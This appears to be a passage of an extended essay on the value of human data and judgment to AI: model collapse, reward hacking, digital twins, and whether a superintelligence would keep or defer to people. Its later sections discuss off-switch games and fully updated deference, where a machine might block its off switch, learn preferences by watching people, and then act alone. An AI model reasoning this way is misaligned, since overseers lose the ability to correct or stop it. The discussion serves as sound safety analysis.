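Information can also disappear when models learn from other models' output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse, in which models get worse as successive generations train on synthetic data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that careless use of such data makes rare events vanish from a model's output.

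Suppose 1% of people give a certain answer, and a new model learns from 100 answers generated by an older model. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer won't appear among them, and if it doesn't, the new model may never give it. A model trained on the new model's answers then can't recover it. If models keep training on each other's answers with no real data, they end up giving everyone the same answer.

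Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that developers can prevent this by adding the synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of new examples generated by the previous model. If the new examples replace the old ones, every generation adds the same amount of random error, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times the original. If the new examples are added to the old ones, each has less influence as the collection grows, so the error is only 1.55 times the original after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times.

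Later papers disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data are insufficient and that developers need more than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

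These results partly concern different questions. In the calculation above, keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error never falls below its starting point. A developer could therefore avoid collapse and still gain nothing from the synthetic data. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), theorists have paid little attention to the case where new human data and new synthetic data keep arriving together, as they do on the internet.

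AI feedback can deteriorate in a similar way. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained an AI judge on its own earlier verdicts, and it had to infer from users' conversations what they wanted. Although the answers it judged stayed the same, it became stricter with each round of training and eventually rejected nearly everything. They argue that a fixed reference, such as a written list of criteria or a judge that doesn't change, can prevent this drift.

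Model collapse is therefore a weaker argument for employing people than it first appears. It shows that human data as a whole are very valuable, but the usual remedy is to keep an archive of those data, which requires no further payment to the people who produced them. New contributors are needed mainly where the archive is out of date or incomplete.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

Even plentiful human feedback is an imperfect signal of people's interests, because labellers report which answer looks better. A chatbot trained against a reward model may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues give repetitive and overlong answers as examples. The danger grows with training, because the chatbot moves towards unusual answers that the labellers never saw and that the reward model may score badly wrong.

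Labellers can also miss a flaw that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, changes the usual formula so that the log-odds of choosing answer a over answer b are

η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better a really is, β (unrelated to the β in DPO) is how much attention the labeller pays, and η is the pull of superficial features. Suppose a careful answer is better than a misleading one by two points. Attentive labellers, with a β of 1, choose it 88% of the time. If the flaw is hard to spot and β falls to 0.1, they choose it only 55% of the time, and a standard reward model concludes that the answers are almost equally good. If the misleading answer also sounds more confident, so that η is −0.5, only 43% choose the careful one. A million more labels like these would make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, and would teach the chatbot to sound confident.

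An even split can also mean that people disagree. If half want short answers and half want long ones, a single score for everyone will show no preference, and the chatbot may suit neither group. PRISM records which of its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, made each choice, so developers can at least look for such differences.

Uneven attention can produce a false ranking even when most people choose correctly in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, and B is better than C. In that example, 52.5% of people choose A over B, and the same share choose A over C, but 62.2% choose B over C because the difference between B and C is easier to see. The scores that best fit these choices rank B above A.

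Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. No set of scores could fully explain the votes, and the mismatch was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.008). Inattention could be the cause, but so could pooling votes from different people and different questions.

Xing also proves that, when attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention requires about four times as many labels. A developer may therefore learn more from a few people with time to check an answer than from thousands of quick votes.

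## Replacing real people with simulated ones

An AI company that needs a few careful labellers would not have to hire them again if it could simulate them. Simulation could also replace people who are consulted because they know their own minds, such as shoppers, patients and voters. A person's tastes tend to be related, so their answers to 500 questions about their habits, politics and personality would probably help predict their answer to the 501st. A model that could predict the remaining answers could fill in surveys, test products or even vote in that person's place. It could keep answering indefinitely, and each extra answer would cost almost nothing.

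This objection is compatible with the data processing inequality, since a person's existing answers may already imply the next one. It also doesn't require a perfect simulation of a person, because a poll or product test needs only a good enough copy.

Researchers call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample, and some early results were impressive. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a project that used GPT-4 to imitate people with particular demographic profiles. The model's predictions of 476 effects from 70 national survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. Ipsos, Toluna and Qualtrics now market synthetic respondents or panels.

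### How to build a digital twin

A digital twin imitates one particular person. Its builder usually prompts an ordinary language model instead of training a new one. The prompt contains a record of the person's past answers, a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation", because no record captures a whole person.

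*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews to build simulations of real people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then completed surveys and took part in experiments, and repeated both two weeks later. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the same answers as the participants 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the simulations matched them 85% as often as they matched themselves.

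*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites a slightly higher figure from the same project, 86%, for agents given survey answers as well as interviews. Agents given only demographic facts reached 74%, so a few facts such as age and political views accounted for most of the score. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief about the project, suggests using such agents to test interventions and theories. The agents reproduced the same four of five experiments as the human participants, but they exaggerated the effects. In one experiment, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among the agents.

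The other main project, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), has the advantage that anyone can download its data. The researchers paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer 500 questions over three waves, on topics including personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and to repeat some of them in a fourth. They held back the answers to 88 questions and gave each person's simulated twin the rest. The twins were 71.7% accurate on the held-back questions, about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers (81.7%).

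### What the accuracy scores hide

These percentages are less impressive than they look. For questions with a numerical scale, Toubia and colleagues defined accuracy as one minus the ratio of the error to the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is 83% accurate. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only a little over half the gap between guessing and the people's own accuracy.

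Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the twins with a rule that predicts everyone will give the average answer. In their reconstruction of the test, the rule was 75.6% accurate and the twins 72.7%. The rule also outperformed the twins in the other three datasets they examined. This shows that a twin can score well without any information about the person it imitates, although the rule can't replace twins in practice, because finding the average requires asking people the question.

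Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of the Twin-2K-500 twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same panel back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers ranked people perfectly, and 0 would mean that they gave no indication of how people ranked.

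| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The question only | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The question and the person's full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues identified five distortions that help explain this. One is that the twins were too alike, varying less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also stereotyped, since the twins with full records answered more like the demographics-only twins than like the people they represented. The twins also showed a representation bias, with greater accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

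The twins also had ideological leanings. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. Finally, they were too rational and too well informed. Toubia and colleagues had already seen this when they asked about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu that carried a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, put the same question to twins built on five other models, and between 0.2% and 9.4% refused.

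Famous experiments can hide this last distortion, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong tendency to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, as people do, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency.

### Why richer descriptions help so little

Giving a twin more information about its person helps it predict how that person differs from the average. To measure how much it helps, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from each person's answer. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, a model with no personal information explained 0.10% of the variation in the resulting differences. Demographic facts raised this to 2.19%, and the full record to 4.44%.

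Some of the remaining variation could be unpredictable noise, such as a careless click. But Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their differences from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and a general description of that person may reveal neither. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific information, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

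The twins predicted people's answers much better on politics than on other subjects, perhaps because the records included each person's party and ideology. On ten questions about government policies, they recovered roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific information, compared with less than 1% on the other questions. A twin may therefore be a more useful guide to how someone would vote than to how they would judge a gamble.

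Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, made the twins' answers as a group vary more like human answers in the mega-study, but it reduced what they revealed about particular people, both there and in Twin-2K-500. A simple statistical model that used the same Twin-2K-500 records explained 15.4% of people's differences from the average, compared with 5.3% for the twins. So the records contain more information than the language model extracts, though the statistical model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question.

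A similar comparison in the mega-study was somewhat favorable to the twins. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on people's records and their answers to each new question. The program needed about 180 people's answers to match the correlation the twins achieved without seeing any. But even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

### Averages without individuals

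Suppose two customers rate a new sandwich 9 out of 10 and two others rate it 3, so the average is 6. If the simulated twins of the first two give it 3 and those of the other two give it 9, the average is still 6, but every individual prediction is wrong. Ahn and colleagues similarly reassigned the mega-study's predictions, giving each participant those made for somebody else. This preserved the averages but reduced the share of individual differences that the predictions explained from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

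A shop that only wants to know whether to stock the sandwich might not care. An election would also have the same winner if the twins' votes were shuffled among the voters, since only the totals matter. But nobody can know whether the twins' totals are right without asking real people, and the totals are sometimes badly wrong. About 45% of Twin-2K-500 participants supported increased deportations, but 74% of the twins opposed them.

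Ahn and colleagues nevertheless found that 35 of 52 studies that applied simulated respondents checked only averages. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions.

### Using a few people to correct many twins

Knowledge of individuals is useful even to someone who cares only about the average, because it lets them ask fewer real people. Prediction-powered inference makes this possible by using a small human sample to correct a model's error, as Xia and colleagues did with AI labels.

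Suppose a city simulates a very large random sample of its residents, and 62% of these simulated twins support a new bus lane. The city also polls 400 randomly chosen residents, and 58% of them support it, compared with 65% of their own twins. The twins overstate support by 7 points, so subtracting 7 from 62 gives an estimate of 55% for the whole city.

The same calculation can start from the real people:

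estimate = people's average + λ × (all twins' average − sampled people's twins' average)

With λ equal to 1, this is 58 + (62 − 65), or 55% again. The twins' answers suggest that the 400 residents happen to be keener on buses than the city as a whole, and the formula adjusts for that. Shuffled twins couldn't reveal this, because their answers would be unrelated to the sampled residents.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced the weight λ because the twins might be inaccurate. If λ is 0, the formula ignores the twins and the estimate is the human average of 58%. With the best λ, adding twins can't make the estimate less precise than using the people alone, but a λ estimated from a small sample may differ noticeably from the best one.

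If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, the best λ removes a share ρ² of the estimate's variance. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so with unlimited twins, n people are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people without twins. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the same rule in a different form, in which the number of people required falls by a share ρ². They also show that this is a limit on any method for estimating an average from such predictions, at least when a straight line describes how answers vary with predictions.

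| Correlation | What 1,000 people are worth with twins | People needed to match 1,000 without twins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,001 | 999 |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 960 |
| 0.4 | 1,190 | 840 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 190 |

With the mega-study's average correlation of 0.2, a study would need only 4% fewer people, while a correlation of 0.7 would nearly double its effective sample size. The gain also depends on the number of twins. For n people and N additional twins, Wang and colleagues replace ρ² in the formula with ρ²/(1 + n/N). With a correlation of 0.7 but only 1,000 additional twins, 1,000 people have an effective sample size of about 1,325, compared with 1,961 if the number of twins were unlimited.

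None of this includes the cost of building the twins. Toubia and colleagues paid their participants about $76,000 in total. At $5 per respondent, reducing a later survey's sample from 1,000 to 960 would save $200, so recovering that money would take about 380 such surveys. A company that already holds detailed records about its customers would have a much stronger financial case for building twins.

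### Can today's twins replace part of a sample?

Wang and colleagues use the term statistical substitutability for how far a model's predictions can reduce the number of real people who must be measured for a valid result. They tested it on 12 two-group experiments from Twin-2K-500. For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between people's responses and those of their simulated twins within each group, because people and twins can both react to an experiment even if the twins' responses don't predict which people reacted more than others.

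The twins got the direction of the effect right in seven of the 12 experiments. In one, which tested whether people take more risks when the same choice is described as a loss, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins. But the correlation was 0.003, so using the twins could not have reduced the number of participants needed by even one. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.7%. In that experiment, the twins got the direction of the overall effect wrong.

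The researchers then asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. This requires ρ² to exceed 0.10, which means a correlation above about 0.32. None of the experiments reached this, and for each of them, all 500 simulated attempts to make up the shortfall failed. In smaller studies it occasionally appeared possible, partly because a correlation estimated from about a hundred people can be too high by chance.

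One possible explanation is that a person's record is a poor guide to how they will react to a psychologist's puzzle. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that should have suited the twins better. In an earlier study of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans, each side thought the other was roughly twice as hostile as it was. A person's party is directly relevant to these attitudes, and the models had this information.

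| Older to newer model | Average error, in points | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 | 44.8 to 23.3 | 0.190 to 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 to 69.4 | 0.017 to 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 to 15.8 | 0.195 to 0.187 |

The newer models were closer to the average human results in all three families, but the correlation rose in only two. The largest saving in any of these comparisons was 6.9%. The models differed in more than age, so this is weak evidence about how fast twins will improve. A future model may do much better. But a model that gets better at matching averages doesn't necessarily get better at predicting individuals, so the two abilities need separate tests.

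Twins with little individual information can still be useful before a study begins, for example to find a confusing question or choose which of 20 product ideas to test on people. That could reduce the demand for people in pilot studies even if the final study needs as many as before.

### How many real people a task still needs

Wang and colleagues' recommendations suggest the following procedure for a survey or product test.

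1. Decide what to estimate, for which population and how precisely. If the city wants the bus lane figure to within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about 1,067 people without twins.
2. Choose the model, the prompt and the records before seeing the results. Cummins reanalysed a published silicon sample in 66 different ways, all of them defensible, and its correlation with the human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Someone who tried them all and reported the best could make a poor simulation look good.
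3. Ask a random sample of real people from that population, and compare each person with their twin. If the study compares groups, calculate the correlation within each group.
4. Work out the smallest possible human sample, which is the original number multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.4, the city would need at least 896 people however many twins it had. With 950 people, it would need about 2,070 additional twins.
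5. Run the survey, correct the twins' answers and check whether the result is as precise as planned. Any people who helped to choose or adjust the twins count towards the cost.

The third step needs a fairly large sample. If 200 people give a correlation of 0.4, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.51, which puts the smallest possible sample between about 790 and 985. A cautious planner would use the larger number, and the twins would then save the city fewer than 100 interviews.

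The calculation applies only to averages. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation between patients unexplained, so a twin is a poor guide to whether a particular patient would accept a risky operation. Asking the patient is a small burden compared with the harm of operating on someone who would have refused. A twin might still be worth consulting if the patient is unconscious and the only alternative is a relative's guess.

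### When people change their minds

A twin's record stops on the day its person last answered a question. Language models can read the news, so in principle a twin could work out how an event would change that person's views. Zhang and Ma tested this using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the twins the date, the state of the pandemic or what had recently happened, and the models usually recognised this information. But it barely affected their accuracy, which for one model stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. (If people's own answers hardly changed during the pandemic, there would have been little for the twins to gain.)

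Reusing an old correction in a survey is especially risky when people change their minds. Suppose a cyclist dies on a trial section of the city's bus lane, and support falls from 55% to 45%. If the simulated residents still give 62%, subtracting last year's correction of 7 points gives 55% again, and the number of simulated residents makes this wrong estimate look precise. A new sample of real residents would reveal the change.

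Moving a correction from one group of people to another involves the same risk. Wang and colleagues applied corrections from the partisan study to twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants. This usually brought the twins closer to the original study's results, but with one model and prompt it moved them further away. Since the Twin-2K-500 participants had never answered those questions, nobody could check whether the corrected answers were right for them.

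Pollsters therefore have a lasting reason to ask real people, but they don't need to ask many. A few hundred new answers would be enough to detect a ten-point fall in support. That number is about the same for a city of 100,000 as for one of ten million, so any one resident of the larger city could wait a very long time to be asked.

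## Whether a superintelligence would keep people for what they reveal

Pollsters still survey real people because their clients want accurate polls. A superintelligence that answered to no one would need its own reason to consult people, or even to leave them alive. Some writers think curiosity would be enough, because people are too complex to model and a machine that wanted knowledge would keep real ones to study. A more careful line of research starts with a machine that wants to serve people but is unsure what they want.

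### The argument from complexity

The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* bases its argument on three ideas. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million zeros have a very short program, but the shortest program for a string with no pattern is about as long as the string. The author suspects that a human life is like the string with no pattern, and that a full description would therefore be as long as the life itself. The second idea is computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it step by step. The third is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they ruin any forecast. In billiards, a forecast of the ninth collision has to account for the gravity of somebody standing by the table, and a forecast of the 56th has to account for every particle in the universe.

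The author concludes that any model of humanity would be incomplete, so a machine that wanted to learn would preserve the people themselves. He also raises a worry from the novelist Iain M. Banks that a simulation detailed enough to predict people might consist of conscious beings, in which case switching it off would kill them.

People are more compressible than this suggests. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information in English text at about one bit per character, whereas randomly chosen letters would carry 4.7. A good enough program could therefore shrink a diary to roughly a fifth of its size. It may still be impossible to copy a whole life exactly, but that alone wouldn't make the life worth studying. The results of a million coin tosses, for example, contain a million bits and can't be compressed, but they are useless for almost any purpose.

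The argument from chaos has the same weakness. Unpredictability alone would not give a superintelligence a reason to preserve something. A snooker break is hard to predict, but watching one shows where the balls stopped and helps little in predicting the next. Irreducibility rules out exact shortcuts but leaves room for useful approximations, such as predicting the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The author accepts that approximate models of people will do for routine purposes, but thinks they will fail on rare events, such as a small invention or an unforeseen cultural shift. That is plausible, and the poor record of digital twins at predicting individuals is consistent with it. But it would give a superintelligence a reason to keep people only if it cared about the events its models miss.

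Banks's worry doesn't fill this gap in the argument, because it would restrain only a machine that already objected to killing conscious beings. Such a machine would have a reason to spare people no matter how little it could learn from them.

### Digits of pi and better specimens

A commenter on the essay objected that the same argument could justify destroying people. The commenter reasoned that a machine bent on learning as much as possible should build ever larger computers to calculate more digits of pi, since there is no other way to learn them, and that it could use the atoms in people to build them. The author replied that a machine becomes superintelligent only by valuing increasingly complex subjects, so it would rather study humanity than pi. He is right about pi by his own measure, because a short program generates every digit. But noise scores as high as humanity on that measure,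 so he still needs to explain which complex things are interesting.

Another reply was that the most interesting things are usually designed to be interesting, and nobody designed humanity to teach a superintelligence as much as possible. Unless the superintelligence was studying humanity itself or the past, it could probably build something more informative.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has faced much the same objection. In July 2023 he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that an AI that tries to understand the universe will want to see how humanity develops, because Earth is more interesting than a planet of rocks. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that people are more interesting than rocks but doubted that they are more interesting than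 whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots, all much alike, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity." Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

Musk's reply is better than the essay's because it compares the added benefit of keeping people with the added resources it would take. If the machine gave up almost nothing to keep people, even a faint interest in them would be enough. A machine spread across the solar system might well give up very little, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Early on, though, the machine would be on Earth, using the same land and electricity as people. People could also switch it off or build a rival, a danger Musk's comparison leaves out.

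The AI also needs the right kind of curiosity. Patel noted that Soviet and Nazi physicists were rigorous about physics, but that this didn't make them people one would want in power. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

### How many people, and on what terms

A third commenter accepted that a machine would need real people to calibrate its simulations, but thought it could do without them afterwards. The author doubted that anyone could calibrate a simulation of humanity well enough for that. His doubt is reasonable if people keep changing, because an old calibration would go out of date.

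Even so, a simulation could be checked with far fewer than eight billion people. A random sample of about 960,000, or about 0.012% of the world's population, would measure the share of humanity holding any given opinion to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The author's point about rare events is the best argument for keeping more people. If only one person in ten million would come up with a certain idea, a sample of that size has about a 9% chance of including anyone who would.

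The machine might not treat them well, either. One commenter on the essay imagined an "Alien Zoo", in which real people live on thousands of real planets under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance. When Patel observed that humans who study the universe don't try to spread chimpanzees across it, Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. A reserve is better than extinction, but its residents don't set its boundaries. Curiosity may also motivate harm, because experiments often teach more than observation, and some of the most informative experiments on people would be cruel.

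### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a different goal, which is to do whatever is best for a particular human. The robot is uncertain exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth u to the human, where u may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

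If the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

gain = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

where E is the average over what the robot believes. The first term is the result when the human picks the better option in every case, and the second is the best the robot can do by itself. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. In other words, it is the marginal value of the human's signal, which here consists of pressing the switch or leaving it alone. A switch that lightning might trip at random would offer no such gain, because lightning knows nothing about u.

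Suppose the action's value, u, is either +10 or −10, and the robot is 60% confident that the action is good. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for the person is worth 6, a gain of 4, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad. The table also shows what happens if the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Acts alone | Defers to a perfect judge | Defers to someone who errs 5% of the time |
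|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, deferring to a perfect judge gains only 0.1, and deferring to the fallible person loses 0.4. With stakes like these, deferring is better only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car's task is clear and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

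Their model is more favorable to adults, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 5% of the time when u is ±10 would err only about 0.015% of the time when u is ±30. A robot that was 99% confident would then gain about 0.3 by asking. If that assumption is realistic, people would keep their say longest over the biggest decisions. But people can only be more careful if they see what is at stake, and a superintelligence's most important plans may also be the hardest to understand.

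Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure. In the researchers' simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, and that making it do so is a difficult open problem. If somebody solved that problem, people's information would give them a say in what the robot does, but they wouldn't need to be informative to survive. The robot would look after them, according to its understanding of their interests, even if it had nothing left to learn.

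### A machine that prefers not to ask

Even a machine with the right goal might decline to consult anyone. The theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts both assumptions. A machine that gave extra weight to the worst case might avoid information because it could be misleading. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine that isn't certain to update correctly can have good reason to turn down free information.

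The AI may also mishear the answer. Neth describes an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking gains only 0.5, so if Rob misheard more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers, it would do better to book without asking.

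### Does deference end once the machine has learned enough?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what people want. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection. Suppose the people of a town want its spare land to become either housing or parkland, and a machine in charge of the land thinks the two equally likely. If it splits the land, it achieves 50 out of a possible 100. If it lets people switch it off, they will build what they want, though less efficiently than the machine could, and achieve 70. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. But the machine could block the switch, watch people until it knew which they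 preferred, and then achieve nearly 100. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to resist being switched off even while it was still unsure.

The town would be better off not having pressed the switch if the machine learned the right answer, but the machine might learn the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that has concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It needs people only to tell it the colour, and after that it has no reason to listen to them.

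The same article reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute raised the objection. Russell maintained that a machine whose beliefs converge gradually from a weak starting point would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the paper. He also thought that a rule for learning human values was real progress, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is more useful than a guess at one. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be simpler than a full list of human values. But he argued that nobody would be able to stop the machine if the rule were flawed, or need to if it were perfect. He thought the machine would always do better to extract the information and then act alone.

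If people's preferences change, the machine never finishes learning them. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a person's view of an action flips between +10 and −10, and the machine is certain of today's view. After a year without new information, asking a person who never errs is worth 0.2, and after ten years it is worth about 1.7. If the person errs 5% of the time, asking becomes worthwhile only after about two and a half years. Changing preferences could justify consulting people indefinitely, though not very often.

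The machine may not have to ask, however. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists among its premises that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. This makes people indispensable as a source, but a machine can watch them without giving them a veto. It might also influence the people it watches. Neth warns that Rob could have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy, and that an off switch wouldn't solve this. Changing preferences give a machine a good reason to keep observing people, but less reason to keep obeying them.

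People have an excellent reason to want an off switch, because the machine's model may be wrong, but the machine acts on its own estimate of that risk. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that its actions are good when only 60% of them are. It would calculate that deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time would lower its expected payoff by about 0.5 per decision, when deferring would actually raise it by 3.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cases like this, in which the machine learns values from people but starts with a faulty model of them. Such a machine can refuse instructions and cause large losses. To prevent this, it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

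Yudkowsky's side seems right that uncertainty about human values doesn't by itself guarantee lasting deference. Russell's side can still reasonably hope that the machine will defer for a long time if it remains unsure about the most important decisions and people remain good judges of them. Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would defer.

### Ten bits a second

A rough idea of how much information people produce helps to put both arguments in proportion. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit. Their other examples give similar figures. One champion took about 5.5 seconds to memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and since the cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, that is roughly 12 bits per second. The activities they list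 range from about 5 to 50, with speech at 39. (The 60 bits per second that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite for conscious reasoning is a little higher still.)

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it includes which key a person presses but not how hard. Jiang also cautions that these measurements can't rule out a faster stream of thoughts inside the head. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, where most of a person's information flows. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide, to within a factor of about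 five, to what people deliberately express, though a poor one to everything a sensor could learn from their bodies.

By comparison, a high-quality YouTube video streams at about 8 million bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. One stream carries as many bits as about 200,000 people talking, or 800,000 people at 10 bits per second. At that lower rate, everyone on Earth would fill about 10,000 streams. A machine collecting as many bits as possible could get them far more easily by pointing cameras at the sea. Some of the human bits also wouldn't be new to it, because the estimate of one bit per character dates from 1951 and a better predictor of text would learn less from each character.

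The bits Musk describes are special because they are about humanity, and they can be valuable even at a low rate. In the off-switch game, when the robot is 60% confident, a perfect judge's answer contains just under one bit and is worth 4. A machine that served people could have good reason to wait for that bit. But the low rate also makes people easy to record. At 10 bits per second, everything a person could express in a hundred years without sleep would take up less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

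## Human checking of AI work and the upkeep of human knowledge

However complete a record of the past is, it can't contain anyone's verdict on work that an AI has yet to produce. Somebody still has to read the new contract or try the new program and decide whether it is right. Catalini and colleagues expect this checking to become the main limit on what an economy can produce. The simplest version of their model gives each task two costs:

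cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

Task difficulty, i, runs from 0 to 1, and K is computing power multiplied by accumulated knowledge. In the second line, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. The delay matters because a checker who approves something is accountable for it until the outcome is known.

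Suppose an expert's wage is 100, their experience is 10, and a client will pay at most 50 for a check. Checking costs 10 if mistakes take a day to surface and 300 if they take a month. The cost rises in proportion to the wait, so the client will pay to check only work whose mistakes surface within five days. More computing power doesn't extend that limit.

Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a person, and they check the machine's work when the budget allows. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

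| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
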